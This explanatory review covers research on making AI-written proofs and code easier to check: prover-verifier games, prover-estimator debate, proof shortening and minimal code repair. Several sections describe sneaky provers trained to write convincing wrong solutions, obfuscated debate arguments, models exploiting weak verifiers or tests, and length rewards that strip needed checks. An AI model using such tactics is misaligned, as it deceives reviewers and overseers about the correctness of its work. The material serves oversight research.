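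In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the running-time exponents for 3SUM and APSP to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal research version of Anthropic's model Claude had found the algorithm in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. The authors then worked to understand, simplify and strengthen it. Claude had also devised its own reduction, a way of turning one problem into another, to connect the new algorithm to the older problems, but the authors replaced it with reductions already in the literature.

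For a reader who knows that literature, Claude's reduction was needless complexity, because it was one more argument to check and added nothing to the result. The known reductions also make it easier to see how the result fits with earlier work. But the authors also added material, including a data structure that answers queries one at a time, so we can't judge from the length of the finished paper how much of Claude's proof was unnecessary.

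After the paper was written, Anthropic used a model to certify its main results in Lean. The certificate covers 3SUM and APSP with whole numbers. The paper does not list its versions for real numbers as formalized, so readers still have to check those arguments themselves.

Within days, Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, simplified the argument further, with help from AI agents. The core of both proofs is a way to calculate selected entries of a large matrix product without calculating each one separately. In the simplified version, the basic step is an identity for the sum p₁q₁ + p₂q₂. Set p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂. Then for any x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂ and y₃,

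p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ = Σ [(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ] − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

where the sum runs over j = 1, 2, 3. The right-hand side has seven products instead of two, which looks like a step backwards. But the x's and y's can be anything, so Karingula and Lovett choose them in such a way that the six products in the sum always come from one common collection. Each entry uses a different set of six, but every product in the collection serves k entries, where k is a whole number that the authors can choose. Each entry needs only the last product to itself. The rule therefore uses 6/k shared products per entry, which is about 0.07 when k is 81. Applying the rule repeatedly produces the savings.

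Anyone who can multiply out brackets can check the identity in a few minutes. The simpler proof gives weaker exponents, which the authors didn't try to optimize. Whether the material they left out was needless depends on the task. The sharper calculations are unnecessary for refuting the old assumption, since any improvement in the exponent does that, but someone who wants the best known running time needs them. Follow-up proofs of the result on the exponential-time hypothesis also gave up stronger exponents for simplicity, and Fortnow recommends starting with one of those.

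### Training a model to shorten Lean proofs

Experts can't rewrite every AI-written proof by hand, but part of the work can be automated because Lean can check that a shortened proof is still valid. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to shorten Lean proofs. They point out that developers reward AI provers only for correctness, so training doesn't favor short proofs. One system's Lean proof of a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad ran to 4,357 lines and had 16 times as many characters as the informal version.

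Gu and colleagues started with 145,000 AI-written Lean proofs. In each round of training, the model proposed four shorter versions of every proof, and Lean discarded the invalid ones. The researchers then trained the model on the shortest valid version if it was at least 20% shorter, and started the next round with the shortened proofs. They also trained a version by reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model based on the fraction of the proof it removed and gave no reward for an invalid proof.

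To shorten a new proof, a simple program first deletes steps that do nothing. The model then writes many candidates, keeps the shortest one that Lean accepts, and repeats the process on the result.

| Proofs | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Reduction per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, competition problems (194 proofs) | 334 | 75 | 88% on average |
| PutnamBench, harder undergraduate contest problems (75 proofs) | 1,468 | 811 | 57% on average |
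| 2025 Olympiad problems (4 proofs) | 22,665 | 11,737 | 44% to 54% |

Short proofs shrank by a larger fraction than long ones, so the average reduction per proof on miniF2F is greater than the fall from 334 to 75 tokens suggests. At least this much of the proofs was unnecessary, and a better optimizer might shorten them further. The reductions are strong evidence that rewarding a prover only for correctness produces a lot of text that a machine checker doesn't need.

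These results are weaker evidence about what a human reader needs. Gu and colleagues argue that long proofs are hard for people to understand, but they don't report testing whether people found the shortened ones easier. They measure length by counting tokens of Lean code, excluding comments. A proof can get shorter by naming and explaining fewer intermediate results, or by leaving a whole argument to an automatic procedure. Sometimes the model replaced a fast argument with a shorter brute-force check of every case, which took Lean longer to run. A person who reads such a proof learns that the theorem holds in every case, but probably not why.

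When the researchers rewarded proofs for needing less computation instead of for being short, these slow proofs disappeared and the resulting proofs were only slightly longer. No similar automatic score exists for how well a proof explains its theorem. Researchers could measure this by giving mathematicians either the original or the shortened proof, asking them to adapt the argument to a slightly different theorem, and checking their answers with Lean.

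## Training a model to be checkable by a weaker verifier

Lean can't check a solution written in ordinary language, and asking people to grade every solution during training is slow and expensive, so Kirchner and colleagues had a much smaller language model judge the solutions instead. If a strong model learned to write solutions that the small one could judge correctly, people might find them easier to judge too.

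To measure the problem they wanted to fix, researchers first used reinforcement learning to train a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math, with a program that graded only the final answer. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer as the model began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though the final answers were still right. Eventually the solutions reached the maximum allowed length, and accuracy dropped sharply.

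People then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They could reliably tell right from wrong when the starting model had written it. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that they were slower with the trained model's solutions and made nearly twice as many errors. Accuracy fell most on questions the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

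Solving a problem a second way can be a useful cross-check, so some of the extra text might have helped a patient reader. But the solutions became garbled as well as long, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the garbling from the effect of the length.

### The helpful prover, the sneaky prover and the verifier

The remedy is a prover-verifier game. The small model is the verifier, which scores solutions. The large model is the prover, and its prompt assigns it one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role it earns reward for *incorrect* solutions that the verifier scores highly. Each round of training has two phases:

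1. The verifier trains on correct and incorrect solutions to problems with known answers, and learns to score the correct ones higher. It uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as a reward model, but the known answer decides which solution should win, instead of a person's preference.
2. The verifier stays fixed while the prover trains in both roles.

The researchers then add the prover's new solutions, including those that fooled the verifier, to the verifier's training data. Both models restart from their original state, so only the data carries over to the next round.

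The sneaky role is meant to make the verifier reliable. Without it, the helpful prover could earn reward by exploiting the verifier's weaknesses, as models do with a flawed reward model. The helpful role encourages completeness (the prover produces correct solutions that the verifier accepts), and the sneaky role encourages soundness (the verifier rejects every incorrect solution).

Kirchner and colleagues prove that, if provers could be any function, a verifier and helpful prover satisfy both conditions exactly when they form part of an equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the verifier commits to its scores first, the provers respond as well as they can, and none of them can gain by changing strategy. Real models are more limited, and training may not find the equilibrium, so the proof supports the design but doesn't guarantee that it works.

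### One round with made-up scores

The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem, and the verifier gives each a score, V. Subtracting the batch's average score gives V′. In the version of the game that worked best, the reward is

V′, if V′ is above 0 and the solution fits the role

−V′, if V′ is above 0 and the solution doesn't fit the role

−1, if V′ is 0 or below

A correct solution fits the helpful role and an incorrect one fits the sneaky role. In a sample problem from OpenAI's post, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions the invented scores in the table, which average 1.0. The table applies both roles to the same four solutions, but in real training each role has its own batch.

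| Solution | V | V′ | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Correct but hard to follow | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong but plausible | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Obviously wrong | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

A model in the helpful role is penalized more for a correct solution that is hard to follow than for a plausible wrong one. The researchers deliberately put convincing the verifier ahead of being correct. They also tried a reward that always put correctness first, but over several rounds it didn't make the verifier consistently harder to fool. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly took on different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking any math.

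Suppose the sneaky prover makes its wrong solution more convincing until that solution also scores 3.0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the verifier now gives the correct solution only a 50% chance of being the better one. The researchers stop the round at about this point, when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions are as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones. In the next round, the verifier trains on these solutions. If it learns to score the correct solution two points above the wrong one, the correct solution's chance rises to 88%, and the sneaky prover has to find another kind of mistake.

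In OpenAI's examples, the round 1 sneaky solution to the age problem claimed that 5 × 9 = 36. The round 3 solution multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, and made the father 75. Each multiplication in the round 3 solution is right, so a reader has to compare it with the wording of the problem to find the error.

### How weak the verifier should be

The size gap between the prover and the verifier mattered, but verifiers between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's size gave similar results. Kirchner and colleagues measured size by the computing power used in the first stage of training.

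Training became unstable when the verifier was 1/10,000 the size of the prover. One sample solution opened with several empty sentences, such as "Let us introduce some useful notations", and ended with a wrong answer. The verifier caused this needless complexity, presumably because it was too weak to tell padding from reasoning.

Training also failed when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover became accurate but hard to read, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model similar to itself. They didn't tune the settings for each size, though, so the limits may be different with better settings.

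Within the useful range, larger verifiers were more robust. The researchers trained separate sneaky provers to attack each verifier. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier 1/100 the prover's size. Attacks on a verifier 1/1,000 the prover's size kept succeeding until round 4. The tests covered three kinds of attack, so a different kind might still work.

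### How well people judged the solutions

In the main human study, 75 people made 15,983 judgments, again with 45 seconds per solution. Each person saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions from different points in training, in random order. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately when they came from later rounds of training. They judged solutions from the end of training about as well as the starting model's, although the trained prover solved substantially more problems.

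The study is good evidence that training against a small model can keep simple math solutions readable for people. But it reports overall accuracy, which combines two kinds of error: accepting wrong solutions and rejecting correct ones. Part of the improvement could have come from people recognizing more correct solutions, with little change in how many wrong ones they accepted.

The evidence about deliberately misleading solutions is weaker. People's accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell from round to round, which would suggest that errors that fool a small verifier also fool people. But this result comes from an earlier pilot in which ten people had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the data, and fatigue alone could produce such a decline. The same pilot supplied the human results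 for the equal-sized verifier and for a version of the game that rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier.

The solutions that people found easy to check included more than the minimum. For the age problem, the starting model wrote two sentences, one of which calculated Shawna's age as 3² instead of 3 × 3. After five rounds, the helpful prover wrote a solution more than three times as long. It restated each relationship before multiplying, so a reader can check the step without going back to the problem. It also wrote that it would calculate Aliya's age, which the problem had already given.

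### The legibility tax

The model trained to be checkable was less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the checkable model's accuracy in the original results at about 60% and the other model's at 80%. This 20-point difference is called the legibility tax. According to OpenAI, the checkable model improved about half as much as the other one.

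As with the length penalty in the trivia experiment, lower accuracy can cancel out the benefit of easier checking. Suppose people accept every correct solution from either model, and also accept 40% of the wrong ones from the model that is right 80% of the time. To break even, they would have to accept only 15% of the checkable model's wrong solutions. The example understates the checkable model's advantage, since in practice people would also reject some correct solutions from the other model that they couldn't follow.

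Kirchner and colleagues suggest two causes for the lost accuracy. The helpful and sneaky provers are the same network, so training in one role may interfere with the other. The prover also has to reason in the text that the verifier reads, so it can't use messy working that might help it. The reward probably contributes too, since it penalizes correct solutions that the verifier scores low.

A similar tension appears in models that weren't trained with the game. Roytburg and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between a reasoning model's accuracy and how much its traces helped weaker models finish the same problems. Adjusting for length barely changed it. The correlation is modest and comes from 12 models that differ in many ways, so it doesn't show that greater ability makes traces less useful.

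### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues proposed a way to make solutions easier to check without losing accuracy. One model could solve the problem without any requirement to be readable, and a second could rewrite the solution for the reader. Kim and Lee built such a system by training a solver only for correct answers, freezing it, and then training a translator in a modified prover-verifier game. In this game, the faithful translator has to keep the solver's final answer and convince the verifier, while the sneaky translator is given the correct answer and has to argue for a different one.

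Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness, which originally required the prover to be right on every problem. Their version requires only that the verifier accept correct solutions. This separates a model's checkability from its ability, since a model can make mistakes and still be fully checkable.

The solver and translator were both versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from 2023, and the verifier was the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. On 1,024 grade-school problems, they got these results:

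| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it couldn't have lost much accuracy. The 22.3% figure overstates the problem with the original game. Kim and Lee used different models, prompts and training methods, and stopped after four rounds, while the translator had eight. They also say their version didn't let the prover reason before writing its solution, which may have caused some of the loss.

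Kim and Lee observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but didn't test whether people found them easier to check. One of their samples suggests that a shorter solution can be harder to check. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The untrained translator took five wordy steps to reach 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculated 42 and 126 and then wrote "Answer: 168", leaving out the addition. The sneaky translator wrote nearly the same two steps and gave 126 as its answer. A reader can still work out what happened, but the missing addition is the step that separates the right answer from the wrong one.

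The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the faithful translator has to present those wrong answers. In Kim and Lee's theory, the translator gets more reward for being convincing even then. In training they reversed this, so a translation of a wrong answer loses more reward the further its score is above the batch's average. But any such translation that scores below average gets a flat −2, while in a batch of four, an above-average one loses at most about 1.7. The best-rewarded translation of a wrong answer is therefore slightly more convincing than average. Training could remove the confusion that often accompanied wrong answers in the study by Palod and colleagues. A human study of the translator should measure how often readers accept the solver's mistakes before and after translation.

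### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

The original game and the translator both assume that a verifier can recognize a wrong solution if the writing is clear enough. That may fail for long arguments, even when every step is easy to read. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported this problem from experiments with debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. One side breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other picks one to dispute. They repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to settle without reading the whole argument.

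Barnes and Christiano ran experiments in which human debaters argued about physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an obfuscated argument, which has a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a huge number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it is prime picks some value X and claims both that the number has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano think a judge might spot this trick, but they couldn't find an equally clear sign of a trick in the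 physics arguments.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge can check 20 of them at random (these numbers are invented). If one step is wrong, the judge misses it 98% of the time and sees 20 steps pass, just as it would if the argument were sound. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest debater would say the same about a sound argument.

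Removing needless complexity doesn't solve this, because a sound argument may have to be long too. In one physics debate, the debaters had reached about 30 claims and were less than halfway through writing out the honest argument. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favor the honest side. Experts may know an answer through concepts and experience that they can't turn into a short argument for a layperson. A rule against long arguments would therefore reject some correct answers along with the obfuscated ones.

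### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the second debater an easier job. It doesn't have to find the flaw, only to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. A debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into a few claims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the claims.
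3. The prover picks one claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right.
4. The debaters repeat the process on that claim, until they reach one that a person can judge.

At the last step the prover's reward is

direction × (truth − estimate)

The direction is +1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The truth is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 otherwise. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

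Suppose the prover makes ten claims, one of them is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says the estimate is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Saying the estimate is too high also averages zero, so the prover gains nothing by hiding the flaw. In the original form of debate, the honest side would have had a one in ten chance of guessing the false claim, and a one in a thousand chance of guessing correctly through three levels of such choices.

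The earlier steps also have rewards, which depend on whether the estimator's probabilities at one level are consistent with those at the level above. These rewards stop the estimator from defeating an honest prover by doubting everything. If the estimator gives a true claim a low probability, it must either repeat that error until a person judges the claim or give inconsistent probabilities before then. The prover earns a reward in either case, and the rewards grow at each level so that this one outweighs earlier losses.

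Debate between a prover and an estimator could discourage needlessly complex code. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a pull request that puts all of a task's logic into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't say where, and the programmer probably can't either. In an ordinary review, the programmer benefits from that confusion. In the debate, the estimator could give the code a low probability of working, and the programmer would have to supply evidence, such as reliable tests, to raise it.

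### What the guarantee assumes

The proof that an honest prover wins requires the prover's argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number that measures how fragile the argument is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two thirds of the published studies. To overturn the majority, a critic would have to discredit a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favorable ones. That makes ρ = 4, however many studies there are. An argument with 100 steps that all have to hold is much more fragile. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could have up to a 100% chance of being wrong, so ρ = 100.

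The new protocol loses its advantage over the original debate when an argument is fragile. With 10 claims per level and three levels, the original needs about 1,000 debates before one catches a flaw. The new protocol needs on the order of ρ³ debates, which is 8 if ρ is 2, but 1,000 if every claim has to hold and ρ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical claims and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. They also had to correct an earlier version of the theory, whose definition of stability made the main theorem wrong.

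When an argument is unstable, an estimator can still defeat a dishonest prover, but it will also defeat an honest one. The protocol therefore limits false acceptances but also rejects correct answers that have only fragile arguments. Barnes, in a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, praised the theory but argued that it shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The original problem was telling sound long arguments from obfuscated ones, and rejecting both doesn't solve it. The objection is right, although a supervisor who most fears accepting a wrong answer may still prefer a protocol that rejects both.

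The guarantee also requires an honest prover to know the answer to every claim it makes. Irving adds that the two debaters should be the same model or similar ones, since a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator can't handle. The people who judge the final claims also must not share a systematic bias.

The estimator may also need a lot of computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on its size that includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims per level. That factor is 128 for two claims but more than 10 billion for ten. An actual estimator might need far less, but the proof covers only arguments that split into a few claims at a time. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one requires the true answers, so developers would have to find the estimator by training.

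### Training debaters, and extending the game to code

The first attempt at such training failed. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models as prover and estimator on questions about long passages, with stronger AI models in place of human judges. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and training barely changed the prover. In a sample debate, the prover's claims had little to do with the question, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had the passage.

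Guan and Hou call the failure structural, but their evidence can't rule out the simpler explanation that their models were too weak to learn the protocol. Their main model had only 1 billion parameters, and the largest, with 8 billion, trained for just 120 steps. They also trained the estimator to match the judges' verdicts instead of using the reward in the theory, and they didn't test deliberately obfuscated arguments. The experiment shows that small models don't easily learn the protocol, but not whether it would work for models that could write coherent claims.

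*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) develops several other forms of the prover-verifier game, in which a weak but trusted verifier exchanges messages with stronger provers, and tests them with language models on a code validation task. A verifier that can ask questions may need less explanation up front, because it can ask only about the parts it doubts. But the verifier in these tests was a neural network, so the results don't show whether people would catch more faults.

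No published study appears to have had people review code from a model trained to be checkable. Kirchner and colleagues name coding as a natural next step, since their method needs only problems with gradable answers. For code, the grades would usually come from tests. If the tests miss a fault, the verifier learns to score the faulty program as correct, and the helpful prover learns to make it convincing. Wen and colleagues have shown that reviewers can easily accept wrong programs from a model trained with weak tests.

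## Training and prompting for minimal sufficient solutions

Training a model against a weaker verifier is expensive and can reduce accuracy. Asking a model to change less costs almost nothing and works fairly well for small repairs. When Zhu and colleagues added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to their repair request, the average excess edit distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131. The cognitive complexity added by repairs fell by 26.6%, and the pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points.

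All 50 model configurations made smaller edits with the instruction, and 40 of them passed the tests more often, so the extra code evidently wasn't needed to pass. The configurations that over-edited most also improved most. GPT-5.5 at its high setting went from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7, which already edited lightly, barely changed.

Other experiments had less consistent results. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 to make minimal changes to faulty programs in Verilog, a language for designing chips. The share of repairs that were both correct and no larger than the reference fix rose from 2.3% to 22.1%, but the share that were correct regardless of size fell from 69.5% to 56.0%. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved on both measures with the same instruction. In *PAFT*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) added "with the minimal change" when asking a small model,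 DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, to repair Java programs. More repairs passed, but the average edit grew slightly, from 142.9 to 148.6 characters.

It is less clear whether asking for minimal changes works on whole projects. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared successful patches from 28 repair systems with developers' own patches for the same issues. Systems whose prompts explicitly asked for minimal changes altered 209% more lines than developers, and systems without that instruction altered 191% more. Goel and colleagues cite this study as evidence that such prompts barely help.

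The comparison can't show how the instruction affects patch size, because nobody ran the same system with and without it. Engineers may be most likely to add such an instruction when their system writes bloated patches. The totals also include test files and leftover scripts. Systems that revised their patches repeatedly produced patches 406% larger than the developers', compared with 96% for systems that didn't, so differences in workflow could easily hide the effect of one sentence in a prompt.

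Some published guidance is more specific than "change as little as possible". Anthropic's *Anti-Overengineering Prompt*, reprinted in an online prompt library, tells Claude Opus 4.5 not to clean up the code around a bug fix. It also tells the model not to add validation "for scenarios that can't happen" and to check data only where it enters from outside, such as user input. *Official Claude Prompting*, a secondhand guide, says Opus 4.5 tends to create extra files and unnecessary abstractions. Anthropic's April 2026 guide for newer models also covers overengineering, according to the summary in *claude prompting best practices*.

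This wording addresses broad validation, the most common type of excess that Zhu and colleagues found in the largest repairs. But the model has to determine which scenarios can't happen, and if it wrongly rules one out, it omits a check the program needs.

### Deleting the excess afterwards

Developers can also remove the excess after a model has written its solution. Goel and colleagues evaluated three ways of doing this without the benchmark's own tests, which a developer fixing a new bug wouldn't have.

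The simplest approach is to stop the agent as soon as its own tests pass. Patches from that point still solved the task 97.3% of the time, but they had only 2% fewer blocks of code than the final patches, so the agents had already written most of the unneeded code.

In a self-audit, the model has to justify each block of its finished patch and removes any it can't. In pruning, a program removes each block in turn and leaves it out if the agent's tests and the project's existing tests still pass.

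| | Self-audit | Pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unneeded code found | 35.5% | 67.3% |
| Share of deleted blocks that were unneeded | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Patches that still solved the task | 98.2% | 89.1% |

The two columns cover different sets of patches because the audit covered 6,345, but pruning could be run on only 2,495. The rest had no usable test command or failed an initial check. A block counts as needed here if the benchmark's tests fail without it or if it adds behavior that the developer's version also has.

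Pruning deleted 863 blocks, of which about 460 were needed. Most of the wrongly deleted blocks handled situations that neither the agent's tests nor the existing ones covered. The 89.1% figure therefore probably understates the damage, since it reflects only what the benchmark's tests detect. The self-audit does less harm but misses almost two thirds of the excess. A team could use it to flag doubtful blocks for the reviewer instead of deleting them.

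Shortening a finished patch carries a similar risk. Luo and colleagues asked Claude 4.5 Sonnet to make patches from four repair systems more concise. The patches became considerably shorter, but each system then solved 29 to 44 fewer issues.

They then trained a smaller model, Qwen-3.5-27B, for this job. In the first stage, it learned to imitate concise patches but cut too much. After its edits, an average of 276 issues per system remained solved, compared with 293 for the same model without this training. In the second stage, it learned to prefer developers' concise patches to its own larger attempts, which raised the average to 332. The final model reduced the average excess in changed lines from 242% to 4%.

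Across the four systems, the refiner broke 93 of 1,300 working patches and repaired 121 failing ones, so the net change in solved issues was between −4 and +24 per system. A developer who refines a working patch therefore has about a 7% risk of breaking it. Luo and colleagues also tried keeping the shorter patch only when it passed the benchmark's tests. That version couldn't lose any solved issues, because the same tests decided which issues counted as solved.

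### Training on small repairs

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to make small repairs in the first place. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 4,141 programs with between one and ten planted bugs each. They then tested it on the same kinds of bugs and on 20 kinds that weren't in the training data. They compared four methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning: the model imitates the exact reversal of each planted bug.
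- Rejection-sampled fine-tuning: the model writes eight repairs and imitates the three smallest that pass.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO): the model learns to prefer its smallest passing repair to its largest.
- Reinforcement learning: the model writes 16 repairs, and a program scores each one.

In reinforcement learning, a repair that fails the tests earns −0.2, and one that passes earns

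reward = 0.1 − excess edit distance

A minimal repair therefore scores 0.1. The earlier example of a one-token fix with 50 added tokens of input checks had an excess of 0.33, so it would score −0.23, slightly worse than failing.

| Method | Pass rate, familiar bugs | Pass rate, new kinds | Excess edit distance, new kinds | General coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
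| Rejection-sampled | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The general coding score comes from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, on which the untrained model scored 32.6%.

The model trained with supervised fine-tuning did best on familiar kinds of bugs, but its repairs passed less than half the time on new ones. A script had planted the training bugs, so the model could do well by learning to recognize and undo those changes. The small size of its edits on new kinds of bugs is misleading because it counts only repairs that passed. Rejection-sampled fine-tuning also trains by imitation, but the model imitates its own repairs, and its pass rate held up on new bugs. So the problem seems to be imitating a narrow set of scripted answers, not imitation in general.

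Models trained with reinforcement learning passed tests on new kinds of bugs about as often as models trained with DPO, with roughly half the excess editing. Reinforcement learning also didn't harm general coding ability. Training only a small set of added parameters worked almost as well. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that minimal editing is more a preference than a new skill.

The preference for smaller edits also carried over to real Java bugs. The trained model's edits averaged 35.3 tokens, down from 51.9, while its pass rate went from 7.4% to 7.0%. The model fixed so few bugs that this is only modest evidence about everyday maintenance.

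Training only for correctness can make over-editing worse. Ke and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to repair Verilog with and without a penalty on edits:

| | Correct | Correct and no larger than the reference fix |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Correctness reward | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Correctness reward with edit penalty | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Trained on the correctness reward alone, the model learned to rewrite programs until they worked. With the penalty added, it fixed just as many programs, and nearly all of its correct repairs were as small as the reference.

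A wrong repair earned 0, and a correct one earned 1 minus a small penalty based on the size of its edit relative to other correct repairs of the same program. The penalty applied only when enough of the model's attempts at a program succeeded, so that the model would learn to fix bugs before learning to keep its edits small.

In their Python tests, this threshold made little difference. When the maximum penalty was 0.05, 91.2% of repairs passed with an 80% threshold and 90.7% with none. The size of the penalty mattered more. Raising the maximum to 0.25 lowered the pass rate to 88.8%.

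Supervised training can also work on unfamiliar bugs if it marks what to preserve. Yang and colleagues aligned each broken program with its fixed version and doubled the training weight of the tokens that appeared in both. With training otherwise unchanged, this raised DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's pass rate on real Java bugs from 8.3% to 10.1% and reduced the average edit from 111 to 81 characters. Quadrupling the weight instead removed the gain in pass rate and most of the reduction in edit size, probably because the model learned to copy at the expense of fixing. Each average covers only the bugs that version of the model fixed, so part of the difference in edit size could come from the versions fixing different bugs.

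### Penalizing length only when the answer is right

The edit penalty that Ke and colleagues used belongs to a wider family of rewards. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the basic form, in which γ is a small constant:

- reward = 1 − γ × length, if the answer is correct
- reward = 0, if it is wrong

One advantage, shared with GR3's multiplicative penalty, is that a wrong answer gains nothing by being short. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) gives another reason not to penalize wrong answers for length, which is that the penalty could discourage the model from trying harder on difficult inputs.

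A fixed penalty per token is still largest for problems that need long answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* warns that simply combining the two rewards often lowers performance, partly because the penalty doesn't match the problem's difficulty. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a penalty by Arora and Zanette that compares an answer's length only with the lengths of other correct answers to the same problem. If every correct answer to a hard problem has about 2,000 tokens, an answer of that length gets only an average penalty.

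Some training methods adjust rewards for the length of wrong answers as well as correct ones. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) relaxes its length penalty on correct answers to hard problems but penalizes overlong wrong answers in full. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) favors longer answers to questions where longer reasoning has been more accurate, and shorter answers where shorter reasoning has. Correctness counts for more than length, but the length term also applies to wrong answers, so a long wrong answer gets a higher reward than a short one on a question that favors long reasoning.

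*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) credits an earlier method with showing that penalizing only correct answers can make training more stable, though the reason was still unclear. Researchers designed these methods mainly to save computing power by shortening a model's reasoning, so they are weak evidence about the code or explanation that a reviewer reads.

### What a brevity reward can remove

A penalty that depends on correctness is only as good as the check of correctness. Suppose a task asks for a function that averages a list and returns nothing if the list is empty:

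```python
def average(xs):
    if not xs:
        return None
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

A version without the two middle lines crashes on an empty list, but it still passes if none of the tests uses one. Suppose the full version has 30 tokens, the shorter one has 20, and the penalty is 0.002 per token. The full version then earns 0.94 and the shorter one 0.96.

Standard GRPO magnifies that small gap because it divides by the spread of rewards within the group. If the model writes only these two versions, the faulty one gets an advantage of +1 and the correct one −1. Those are the same values a right and a wrong answer would get if length didn't count. When every answer in a group passes, even a tiny length penalty can decide what the model learns.

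Agents' tests are even easier to cut, because deleting them can't lower a SWE-bench Verified score. But many of them are useful. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in patched code from 271 tasks, and the agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files. The agents' tests also caught 22.7% of the bugs that the benchmark's tests missed. A reward for shorter patches that counted test files would push a model to stop writing tests.

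Reasoning can also suffer. Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty lowered accuracy on trivia questions, and the translator Kim and Lee trained left out a crucial addition even without one. When the step that contains a mistake is missing, readers lose a chance to catch it.

A model can also shorten code by packing more into each line. For two of the four systems, the refiner that Luo and colleagues trained wrote patches that added fewer net lines than the developers' patches. But those patches scored 23% and 31% higher on a measure based on the number and variety of operators and values in the code. The code could therefore be denser, although the measure varies a great deal from patch to patch.

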